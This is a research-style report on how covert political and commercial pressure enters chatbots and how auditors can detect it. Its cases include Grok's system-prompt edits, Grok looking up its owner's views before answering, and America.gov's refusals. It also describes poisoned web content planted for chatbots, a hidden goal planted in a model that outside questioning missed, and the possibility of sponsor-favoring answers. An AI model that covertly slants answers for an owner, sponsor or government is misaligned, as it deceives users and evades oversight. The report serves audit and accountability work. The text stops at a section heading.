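# Detecting covert political and commercial pressure on chatbot behavior

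## What covert pressure is and where it can enter a chatbot

Covert pressure is influence that changes a chatbot's answers to serve the interests of its owner or an outside party, without users being told. A ministry may want a scandal played down, for example, or a manufacturer may want its product named first. People now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok political and commercial questions that they once took to search engines and newspapers. Each chatbot runs on a language model, a program that composes text one word or word fragment at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. The provider, the company that offers the model to the public, also controls the model's instructions, the web pages it can consult and the filters on its output.

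Cases differ in who wants the change, whether the provider agreed to it, and whether anyone told the users. A change that nobody wanted is not pressure. The provider's agreement doesn't affect how covert the pressure is, but it determines where the evidence is. A provider that agreed, for money or because an official pressed it to, will usually have left a contract, an email or an edited file. (Such official pressure is called jawboning, which is informal government pressure on a private company to change speech that the government could not lawfully order changed.) Sometimes the provider never agreed, as with planted content, which someone publishes so that chatbots will learn or retrieve it and repeat it. The provider's files may then hold no evidence, and the search has to start on the open web. Pressure is still covert if the provider discloses the change but not who asked for it, as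 when it announces a new policy on election questions without saying that a ministry requested it.

Open policy is the practice most similar to covert pressure. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, collect examples: Anthropic aims for "political even-handedness", OpenAI wants ChatGPT to have no political bias, and Google at first restricted Gemini's answers about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Users may dislike these policies, but they can read them. Metaxa and Engler also think that such choices follow "the prevailing political headwinds" as well as the convictions of a company's leaders, so private discussions can shape even a published policy.

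Accidental bias is harder to tell apart from pressure, because the answers can look the same. Models tend to reflect the politics of the places and languages their developers come from. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) found that ChatGPT's answers to a user it knew nothing about were closest to the ones it gave to left-leaning personas, which could happen without anyone asking for it. Ordinary errors are even more common. In a late-2025 test by the rating firm NewsGuard, cited by Metaxa and Engler, ten leading models affirmed false news claims 35 percent of the time. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong on the eve of the midterms. When errors are that frequent, a single wrong answer that favors one side is very weak evidence of bias or pressure.

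### One question on its way through the system

A voter might ask a chatbot, "Which candidate has the better tax plan?" The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a similar request from a liberal Democrat who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in a mayoral primary. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than the council member Nithya Raman. Nothing suggests pressure in that case, since the voter had said what she wanted. But there are at least seven points between a voter's question and a chatbot's recommendation where someone could intervene.

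Covert pressure can enter through a model's **training text**, the enormous collection of writing it first learns from. The provider selects this text, but anyone who publishes can try to get their writing included. Metaxa and Engler cite evidence that training text significantly influences a model's political answers. It will contain little or nothing about a tax plan that a candidate released last month, so this route suits someone who wants to change, over years, how a model describes a party or an economic doctrine.

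In **post-training**, the provider trains the model further to shape how it answers, for instance by rewarding some replies over others. This can change a chatbot's behavior substantially while the product name stays the same. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared two releases of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training. When instructed to persuade, the March 2025 release moved people's political opinions 3.5 percentage points further than the August 2024 release, and the share of its claims that checkers rated accurate was about 12.5 points lower. People other than the provider can also download an open-weight model, retrain it and put it online as a chatbot.

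The **system prompt** is a set of standing instructions that the provider places before every conversation and that the user usually never sees. A line such as "when comparing economic plans, give most weight to growth" would determine many answers to the tax question without naming a candidate. Provider staff with editing rights can add such a line, and so can a business that builds a chatbot on another company's model. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) cites a finding by Bućan and colleagues that a persona in the system prompt determines the answer, not the underlying model. Edits to the prompt of xAI's Grok have changed its political answers in public view, yet Metaxa and Engler find that providers disclose prompt changes inconsistently.

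**Retrieved web pages.** For anything recent, the chatbot searches the web and writes its answer partly from the pages it finds. A campaign, a public relations firm or a foreign government can write pages for it to find. The provider can also favor some sites and exclude others.

**Word probabilities.** At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the provider's software can adjust those numbers before it picks one. Adding a bonus *b* to a word's score multiplies its probability by *e* to the power *b*, and the software then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. If two candidates' names each have a 50 percent probability, a bonus of 0.4 for one of them makes the split roughly 60 to 40. Both names still appear, and no single answer looks odd. In *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, Camargo (2026) calls the commercial form of this "Probability Placement" but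 offers no evidence that any major provider does it. The method is technically feasible, since watermarking systems already adjust word choices in the same way so that software can later recognize machine-written text.

**Output filters** are separate programs, such as Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails, that inspect the user's question or the model's answer and can alter or block either. A provider may tighten them by its own choice or at a government's request. They are the easiest hidden layer to detect because an outright block creates a sharp difference between questions that get answered and questions that don't. For example, if a filter blocked discussion of one candidate's taxes but not the other's, the difference would show up under paired prompts, which are two questions identical except for the name.

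**Advertising beside the answer.** A provider can sell advertising space next to the reply, as OpenAI now does in ChatGPT. A labeled advertisement is not covert, but users can't tell from the label whether the advertiser's payment also influences the answer.

The speeds and costs below are rough orders of magnitude, and the last column follows Camargo where that comparison covers the layer.

| Point of entry | Time to take effect | Cost of intervening | What an outsider can see |
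|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Months, until the next training run | Low for each page published; very high for a provider that retrains | Almost nothing, since few providers publish the text |
| Post-training | Days to weeks | Moderate: staff, example answers, computing | Changed answers, sometimes a new version name |
| System prompt | Minutes | Close to zero | The wording, if the provider publishes it or a user extracts it |
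| Retrieved web pages | Hours to days | Low | Cited links, but not the pages the search passed over |
| Word probabilities | Minutes, once engineers have built the tool | Engineering time, slight computing overhead | Nothing in the conversation; only frequencies across many answers |
| Output filters | Minutes to hours | Low | Refusals and stock phrases |
| Advertising | Hours | The price of the space | The advertisement, on accounts that receive it |

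Changing the system prompt is the easiest and fastest way to intervene from inside the provider, and a single employee could do it. An outsider who finds a slant in the tax answers cannot tell from those answers which row of the table explains it.

### Precedents in search and social media

Search engines faced the commercial version of this problem before chatbots did. In the late 1990s some sold positions in their results, and in 2002 staff of the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to the industry urging clear labels on paid placements. The staff wrote again in 2013 because the labels had become harder to notice. Self-preference, in which a search engine promotes its owner's other businesses, took longer to prove. The European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own comparison-shopping service at the top of results while demoting rivals, and the EU's Court of Justice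 upheld the decision in 2024. The Commission had the results of about 1.7 billion real queries, and anyone could check a rival's position in each of them.

Social media platforms have already faced covert political pressure. Since 2010 British police have run a unit that flags terrorist material to platforms, which then remove it under their own terms of service. The public sees a company enforcing its rules but doesn't see the police request. In 2021 White House officials pressed Facebook and other platforms over posts about COVID-19, a dispute that reached the Supreme Court as *Murthy v. Missouri*. Much of what the public knows about those exchanges comes from emails that courts and congressional committees later obtained. People looked for the emails partly because users knew their posts had been deleted.

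### Why chatbots are harder to study

Neither kind of clue carries over well to chatbots. A search engine that demotes a page still lists it, but a chatbot gives a single composed answer. If that answer leaves out an argument about a tax plan, the argument has no rank to measure and usually no author to complain. Metaxa and Engler attribute the other difficulties to chatbots being dynamic, ephemeral, embedded and personalized.

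Chatbots are dynamic partly by design, since the software chooses words partly by chance and can answer the same question differently each time. In Metaxa and Engler's preliminary work, a prompt needed fifteen to twenty-five repetitions to give a reliable result. Providers may also adjust a model between announced releases. The problem is worse because the answers are ephemeral. Google's AI summaries vanish when the user closes the page, and no researcher can find out today what a chatbot would have answered last spring to a question that nobody asked it then. The same model is also embedded in different products, with different filters around it, and behaves differently in each, so testing it through a developer's connection does not establish how the app on a voter's phone behaves.

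Personalization may be the hardest of the four for an auditor to examine. ChatGPT gained a memory of its users in 2024, and other providers followed. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* tested the effect by adding partisan statements to ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asking eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers shifted with the politics that the statements implied. Two neighbors who ask about the tax plan may therefore get different answers even though nobody intended to mislead either of them, and an auditor with a fresh account sees neither answer.

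### How many people ask, and how far the answers move them

Estimates of political use depend heavily on the wording of the survey. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8 percent of US adults were using chatbots to get election information in mid-October 2026. Of this group, 76 percent looked up candidates' positions and 40 percent, or about 3 percent of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to vote for (*Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information*, 2026). Polls that ask about intentions find higher shares. A May poll by caucusai, in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found that 15 percent of registered voters planned to seek political information from chatbots. A February poll that Metaxa and Engler cite found that 39 percent of voters were at least somewhat likely to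 use them to learn about candidates or elections.

Reported use is the safer figure for judging influence on a particular election, though it probably misses some relevant use, because someone who asks about tax rates may not think of it as election research. Pew Research Center (2026) found that about four in ten adults use chatbots to search for information of some kind. Fewer use them for news. Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that 15 percent of adults do so at least sometimes, up from 9 percent in 2025, and 65 percent never do. Many more people see AI-written answers without seeking them out. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, reports that 77 percent come across these summaries at least sometimes.

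The largest experiment on whether such answers persuade is the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues. They had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average, and measured agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. On average across conditions, the conversations moved opinion 9.4 points relative to a control group. Post-training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 percent, and a prompt telling the model to pack in facts and evidence raised it by 27 percent. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point. The provider therefore controls the strongest methods, and they require no profile of the user. They also lower accuracy, which an auditor can look for. Under the fact-heavy prompt, the share of the newer GPT-4o's claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent.

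Those models were instructed to persuade, unlike an ordinary chatbot answering a tax question. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) comes closer to everyday use. In that study, 4,088 Americans discussed policy proposals, including tax reform, with six models that had no such instructions. About 44 percent of participants said the conversation had changed their views. The shifts were modest compared with those in the persuasion experiments, and they tended to run in the same direction as shifts in deliberative polls, where citizens debate an issue after reading balanced briefings. That is fairly reassuring about models that haven't been told to persuade. But it also means that people revise their opinions after conversations in which nobody is trying to change them, so a party that tilted those conversations would already have people listening.

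There is less evidence on hidden slants and on votes. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots shifted opinion on defense spending by framing it around particular values, without saying they meant to persuade, although some participants whose values clashed with the framing resisted. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment published in *Nature* in which about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris.

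Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that the persuasive effect of conversations shrank from an initial 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. One slanted answer in the spring would therefore move few votes in November. A slant is more serious if it persists through weekly use or appears in the last days of a campaign. Users are unlikely to report it themselves. In the same experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

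## Identifying political pressure: known routes and cases

Users have mostly caught political changes to chatbots when the changes were crude. The known cases are probably a biased sample, since subtle interventions that worked would not be among them, but they are still a good guide to where evidence turns up. An owner can edit a system prompt overnight. A government may run a chatbot itself, buy one, license one or investigate the company behind it, and each produces different records.

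### Owners and staff: Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI runs the chatbot Grok on his social network X, where people tag it in public threads to settle arguments. Grok's replies there are public, so thousands of people can notice at once when they change.

In February 2025, users discovered that an edit to Grok's system prompt had stopped it from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recounts that xAI reversed the edit and blamed "an ex-OpenAI employee that hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". The company's admission confirms the edit, but there is only its word that the employee acted without approval.

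The May episode was much more conspicuous. For several hours on May 14, Grok drifted into discussing "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about a baseball player's salary, the renaming of HBO Max and proposed Medicaid cuts. Someone then deleted many of the replies. xAI ignored reporters for more than a day, then announced that "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt, made at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and hire a team to monitor answers around the clock.

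xAI did not say who made the change. Musk has often posted claims about the persecution of white South Africans, and that same week the US government was admitting some of them as refugees, so there was a plausible motive. A motive doesn't identify the editor, though. Grok did supply one user with the supposed wording of the instruction, but, as Platformer points out, chatbots make things up and Grok's account of its own prompt is poor evidence. The pattern of the answers was more informative. Two computer scientists told the news site 404 Media that a prompt edit is how someone would change a bot's output very quickly, with no regard for the effect on everything else. Answers about baseball that turn into answers about South Africa fit that description well.

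In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days earlier, xAI had added a line to its published prompt telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Many observers blamed that line, and xAI removed it. On July 12, however, xAI said that an update to code upstream of the bot had brought old instructions back into use for about 16 hours. These included instructions not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct and to reflect the tone of the post Grok was answering. This explanation would account for Grok echoing extremist users, but outsiders could not check it. If it is correct, reading the published prompt would not have revealed the cause.

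In another case that month, Musk himself intervened, rather than an unidentified employee. After Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilization, Musk apologized on X for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The New York Times later reported that the next version named low birth rates, a favorite theme of Musk's. People who followed Musk could see that he was intervening, but a user who only asked Grok the question could not.

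In the other incident, users who asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on contested subjects saw in its displayed search steps that it looked up Musk's posts before answering. xAI said the model had no opinions of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Apparently nobody had written an instruction to do this, so an auditor who searched the prompt for one would have found nothing, even though the answers drew on the owner's views.

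### Government as operator: America.gov

On September 29, 2026, the US government launched America.gov, a chatbot that runs on Google's Gemini and on Grok. It is supposed to answer questions about federal services from official sources. *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026), an AFP report in The Straits Times, quotes the chatbot's answers on two consecutive days to the question of whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election. On launch day, the chatbot replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". The next day, it replied, "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections."

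The fuller record is messier than an answer being switched off overnight. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the refusals began on launch day, while Trump was still speaking at the event, and extended to questions about his impeachments and felony convictions. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported mixed results when Lotz and colleagues at the news site Axios tried the chatbot the following morning. It refused to answer Lotz at about 9:15, and also refused an editor in New Jersey, but it told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden won 306 electoral votes to Trump's 232. By the time the article appeared that afternoon, Lotz was getting answers again. Throughout September 30, the chatbot could also still contradict Trump on other subjects, such as his claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

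David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, gave Axios several innocent explanations. The model may treat a question about 2020 as borderline too political, so it answers sometimes and not others by chance. Gemini and Grok may handle the question differently. The site may store an answer and serve it to later users for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance might be responsible but thought the guardrails could also be steering answers toward what the president or the president's party wants.

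Storage explains quite well why two people saw different answers at the same moment, but not where the refusals came from. Chance could produce a few refusals, but it is a weaker explanation for refusals on several topics within hours of a launch at which the Associated Press, Axios and The New York Times had all received answers. An edit to the instructions, later reversed, would fit the sequence. So would an automatic filter that reacted to a sudden rush of political questions. Nobody has published the evidence needed to distinguish these possibilities, which would include dated copies of the system prompt, the filter settings, and a record of which model produced each reply. The size of the change is also unknown, because none of these reports gives a refusal rate (the share of questions the chatbot declines to answer) for either day.

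The White House responded that America.gov "will continue to be updated" to give Americans accurate and reliable information, which neither confirms nor denies an edit. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, did not immediately answer questions from Axios about the site's guardrails. The chatbot refused to share its instructions.

A government is entitled to decide what its own website covers, and a service for finding federal benefits could reasonably decline all election questions. If the government published that rule, it would be open policy. But America.gov users couldn't tell whether a refusal came from a rule, a fault or an official's displeasure. This uncertainty will matter more in early 2027, when the government plans to let people complete forms and applications on the site, including Medicare enrollment.

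### Government as buyer: the "woke AI" order

Governments also buy chatbots from private companies, and can set conditions on what they buy. On July 23, 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14319. The order, Trump (2025), in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agency heads to procure only language models that developers have built according to two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer truthfully when users seek facts or analysis. They must prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
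- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate responses in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

The order lets vendors meet the transparency part of the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents, and it discourages agencies from demanding model weights. It also requires new contracts to make the vendor pay for removing the system if an agency terminates the contract because the vendor failed to comply and didn't correct the problem within a reasonable period.

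The White House budget office issued the details in a memo on December 11, 2025, about three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) repeats the two principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". It covers any language model an agency procures, although for national security systems it only encourages compliance. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies and give staff a way to report outputs that violate the principles. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

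Under the memo, every vendor has to provide an acceptable use policy, summary documents about the model or its data, user guides, and a channel for complaints. Agencies can ask for more if they think they need it, and the memo suggests they may for chatbots that serve the public. The optional items include system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and results of bias tests such as paired prompts on political topics. An agency can therefore buy a chatbot without seeing its system prompt, the part of Grok that someone changed in February and May 2025.

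Agencies may also ask vendors about any modifications they made to comply with regulations from "a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". The answers would reveal changes made for governments such as those of China, the EU or California. The memo has no matching question about changes made at the request of a federal official. Vendors send all of this information to the agency, and no one is required to make it public. Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo directs agencies to amend existing contracts where practicable, and at the latest before they use an option to extend one.

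**How contracts apply the order now.** GSA spent much of 2026 drafting a standard clause for the contracts it manages. The June draft still included an "Unbiased AI Principles" framework (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections to the draft. According to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026), the principles were among the disputed parts.

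The final version took effect on October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" has mostly disappeared, along with the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments. A contractor must now use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and objectivity. This requirement is easier to meet than a promise of neutrality. The government also gained some discretion. It may run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses, and may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the vendor fixed the problem. If a contract is terminated for cause, the vendor pays no more than 25 percent of the affected order for removing the system.

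Contractors must also report, within seven calendar days, any change that materially increases bias in the outputs or makes them less truthful. These reports would be useful to an auditor, but they go only to the government. They would also arrive late for short episodes, such as Grok's May and July 2025 incidents, which were each over within a day.

The clause applies when the government buys a chatbot or similar product and government data passes through it, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. GSA planned to add the clause on November 6 to its schedule contracts, the standing agreements that agencies across the government use to place orders. The budget office's memo remains in force, so agencies still have to address the two principles in new contracts.

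The order itself gives a reason to see its requirements as a buyer's choice rather than political pressure. It says the government should be slow to regulate how AI models sold on the private market behave, but that an agency spending public money is obliged not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideological agenda. Any large customer sets specifications. These are public and apply to every vendor, and a company that dislikes them can decline the business and keep selling to everyone else. The order also cites a real failure, an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and Vikings. People who worry about hidden slants should welcome a customer that asks for system prompts and bias tests.

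Critics doubt that the effects are limited to the contract. Roose's *The Chatbot Culture Wars Are Here* quotes the law professor Genevieve Lakier, who thinks that withholding federal money over outputs the government dislikes "seems like an unconstitutional act of jawboning". Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, calls the standard too vague for providers to meet. A company that can't tell what counts as ideological has a reason to be cautious, and to be cautious in every product, since training a separate model for the government is expensive.

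The buyer's argument seems right about the order's text, which is public and does not cover consumer chatbots, but it is less convincing about the order's likely influence. A system prompt written for one agency affects that agency's staff, but post-training done to win the contract could change the answers of a chatbot that millions of people use at home, and nobody would have to tell them. No one has yet documented such a change in a consumer chatbot. An auditor could look for one by giving the same paired prompts to the government and consumer versions before and after a contract begins.

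### Government as licensor: China's pre-release tests

A Chinese provider cannot refuse the government's terms and still sell to the public. Under interim measures that took effect on August 15, 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public in China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not generate content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. Services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

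A technical document from February 2024 sets numerical requirements for these duties. The provider must build a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords and a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. In a sampled test, at least 90 percent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The provider must also prepare at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. In samples of 300 or more from each set, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and at most 5 percent of those it should answer. The second set must include questions on China's political system, history and culture, so the model has to discuss these subjects acceptably, and a provider can't pass by blocking every mention of politics.

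The pressure is only partly covert. Anyone can read the rules, and a user in China may well assume they apply. But users can't see the list of forbidden questions or the exchanges between provider and regulator. These exchanges can be vague even to the company. An employee of an AI firm in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that the firm had failed its first test for reasons that weren't very clear, consulted its peers, and passed on the second attempt after months of guessing and adjusting.

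Users outside China see the results too, because Chinese companies release models for anyone to download. Researchers have measured censorship in one of these models, DeepSeek. Under a licensing system, an auditor can easily show that the government exerts pressure. Explaining a particular refusal is harder, because the provider writes its own question banks and may block a topic that no official ever mentioned.

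### Government as overseer: the House report

Legislators and law enforcement officials can pressure providers by investigating them, and an investigation can also examine pressure from someone else. In December 2024, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee published a staff report accusing the Biden administration of trying to control AI to suppress speech. The report cited the administration's 2023 executive order on AI, voluntary commitments leading developers had made at the White House, federal guidance on bias and misinformation, and government grants for tools that detect misinformation.

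Those policies existed, and most were public. They are good evidence that officials wanted developers to reduce what the officials regarded as bias and falsehood, and a company hoping for friendly regulation might have listened. But the report contained no message in which an official asked a company to change a chatbot's answers, and no example of a chatbot changing after such a request. Roose notes that three months later, House Republicans demanded information from leading AI developers about whether they had colluded with the Biden administration to suppress right-wing speech. House Republicans would have had less need to ask if they already had such messages. The accusation is unproved, though not absurd, given what the same administration did with social media platforms.

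The demand for records was also a form of pressure. A developer that received it learned that powerful legislators thought its product leaned left, whatever the documents eventually showed. Missouri's attorney general applied similar pressure in July 2025 by opening an investigation into chatbots' answers about Trump. Such inquiries usually leave better evidence than a private phone call, because the letters are often public and dated. An auditor can compare those dates with a baseline record, a stored, dated set of answers to fixed questions.

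### Anticipatory compliance

A company practices anticipatory compliance when it works out what an official would like and adjusts its product without being asked. *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this is ordinary in every heavily regulated industry and lists AI developers' reasons for doing it. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with four of them worth up to $200 million each. The Commerce Department controls export licenses for advanced chips, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission enforce antitrust law, and security authorizations determine which products agencies may buy. When the same government tests models for bias, a developer has strong reason to guess what the tester would prefer.

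The clauses and tests described above add to the incentive, because the cautious response to an unclear rule is to go further than its text requires. A contractor doesn't know in advance what the government will count as "unsolicited ideological content", and a Chinese provider has to guess which questions belong in its refusal bank.

Possible cases of political pressure are easy to find but hard to prove. According to Roose, critics saw capitulation to the right when YouTube allowed more election denial in 2023 and when Meta ended its fact-checking program in 2025. Meta also announced in April 2025, more than three months before the executive order, that it was working to remove a left-leaning bias from its Llama models. Meta may have been courting the new administration, or it may equally have been fixing a real fault, since researchers had been finding a leftward lean in chatbots for years.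 Either motive would produce the same change, and the people involved may have had both.

No request exists in such a case, so even a thorough search will not find one, and a company can truthfully report receiving none. Auditors have to rely on indirect evidence. They can check whether answers shifted soon after an election or a threat of regulation, and whether the shift was larger at companies with more government business. Internal messages or former employees may reveal the reasoning. Outside testing is particularly weak if the company made the adjustment in training. The Foundation for American Innovation describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question the model did not.

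The table pairs each route with the evidence it tends to leave.

| Route | Trace left | Best detection method |
|---|---|---|
| Owner or staff intervention | Prompt text, edit history, abrupt or irrelevant answers | Compare dated copies of the prompt with answers from before and after; seek the internal edit log |
| Government as operator | Instructions, filter settings, messages between officials and contractors | Repeat fixed questions from several places each day, then request the agency's records |
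| Government as buyer | Published orders, contract clauses, vendors' disclosures to agencies | Read the contract, then put the same paired prompts to the government and consumer versions |
| Government as licensor | Published rules and test standards, refusals, stock phrases | Compare the licensed app with a downloaded copy of the same model |
| Government as overseer | Letters, subpoenas, hearing transcripts, emails | Match the dates of contacts against a baseline record; obtain correspondence through courts or legislatures |
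| Anticipatory compliance | No request; perhaps internal memos or a policy change after a political event | Compare the timing and size of shifts across companies with different exposure to the government; interview former staff |

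## Identifying commercial influence: advertising and sponsored instructions

Commercial influence can come from a labeled ad beside the answer, ad text that the model reads, an instruction to favor a sponsor, or training that rewards sales, and each of these leaves different evidence.

| Arrangement | What the model receives | Known use as of late 2026 | What a user can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled ad beside the answer | Nothing, if the provider keeps ads and answers apart | ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode | The ad and its label |
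| Ad text the model reads before answering | The ad, mixed in with its other material | Some operators of tools for AI agents | Whatever the model passes on |
| Instruction to favor a sponsor | A line in the system prompt | Experiments; no confirmed case at a major provider | Nothing, unless the model mentions it |
| Training toward revenue | Nothing new; the preference is already in the model | A concern that critics raise; no confirmed case | Nothing |

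The lack of confirmed cases in the last two rows is not very reassuring, because hardly anyone has looked for them. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) knew of only one audit of ads in a deployed chatbot.

Labeled ads are already common on shopping questions. The search-marketing firm SE Ranking ran 50,000 prompts in 20 categories and found that both ChatGPT and AI Mode showed ads on 25 to 30 percent of commercial queries (Kitson, 2026, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*). Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* also lists Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's Rufus as carrying ads, and dates Perplexity's first ad experiments to 2024. That list doesn't establish whether the models behind those products read the ads. In January 2026, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app (Goldman, 2026,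 *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). In late March, neither Gemini nor Claude had sponsored buttons in its answers, according to Search Engine Land.

### OpenAI's claim that ads do not influence answers

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. By August 11 it had also launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises without qualification that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." Ads are labeled as sponsored and appear separately from the answer. OpenAI shows them to logged-in adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan, and keeps them away from the topics of health, mental health and politics.

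According to the February announcement, OpenAI's software chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past interactions with ads. At the end of August, however, Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that ads followed the current conversation and not past chats or memories. ChatGPT's ad settings include a switch for using past chats and memory, so OpenAI may have changed the default. Auditors should record the switch's setting on every test account.

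The promise implies that the model doesn't read the ads, that no instruction favors advertisers, and that OpenAI doesn't train the model to earn ad revenue. Outsiders can test the first of these fairly well, because people on the Free plan can opt out of ads in exchange for fewer daily messages. An auditor could set up similar accounts, opt a random half of them out, and ask all of them the same shopping questions on the same days, then count how often each group's answers recommend the companies whose ads appeared. Comparing free accounts with paid, ad-free ones is easier but less reliable, since subscribers may be getting a different model.

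The ad-free group is necessary because OpenAI matches ads to topics. Someone who asks about recipes may see an ad for a meal kit, but the answer might have mentioned meal kits anyway. KampaignLab's *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026) reports that 88 percent of advertisers get no citation in the answer beside their ad. This is decent evidence that paying doesn't guarantee a mention. It doesn't show whether paying makes a mention slightly more likely, because nobody knows how many of the other 12 percent the answers would have cited without the ads.

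A small effect would take a lot of questions to find. Suppose ChatGPT recommends a company in 10 percent of answers when no ads are present. Detecting a rise to 20 percent takes about 200 independent answers in each group, but detecting a rise to 12 percent takes about 3,800. (Both figures assume the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of finding a real effect.)

If OpenAI changed the system prompt or the training for everybody, both groups would shift together and comparing them would not reveal the change. Detecting such a change requires answers from before the ads began, or OpenAI's records of what enters the model's input and what its training rewards. OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" in its March update. Those metrics don't measure whether answers are independent, since users would keep trusting a slanted answer if they didn't notice the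 slant.

Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit, *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, which Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published in August 2026. Lurie's team built 91 simulated accounts to see which ads ChatGPT would show users of different incomes and races. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the accounts held more than 127,000 conversations using 335 prompts and received 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or about one ad for every 35 conversations.

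Accounts representing lower-income neighborhoods got more ads. The odds of receiving one fell by 2 percent for each additional $1,000 in the neighborhood's median household income. If that rate held across the range, an account from a neighborhood with a median income $50,000 higher would have about 64 percent lower odds. The audit doesn't establish the cause, which might be advertisers' targeting or differences in the conversations themselves. There was no significant relationship with race, though the sample was too small to rule one out.

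Lurie and colleagues also found that the ads were clearly separate from the text of the answer, which supports OpenAI's claim about layout. But their other reported results concern which ads appeared and who received them, and *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) also describes the work as a study of who sees ads. The study did not test whether the answers would have been different without the ads, so it neither confirms nor refutes the claim that answers are independent of them.

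### Ads that the model reads

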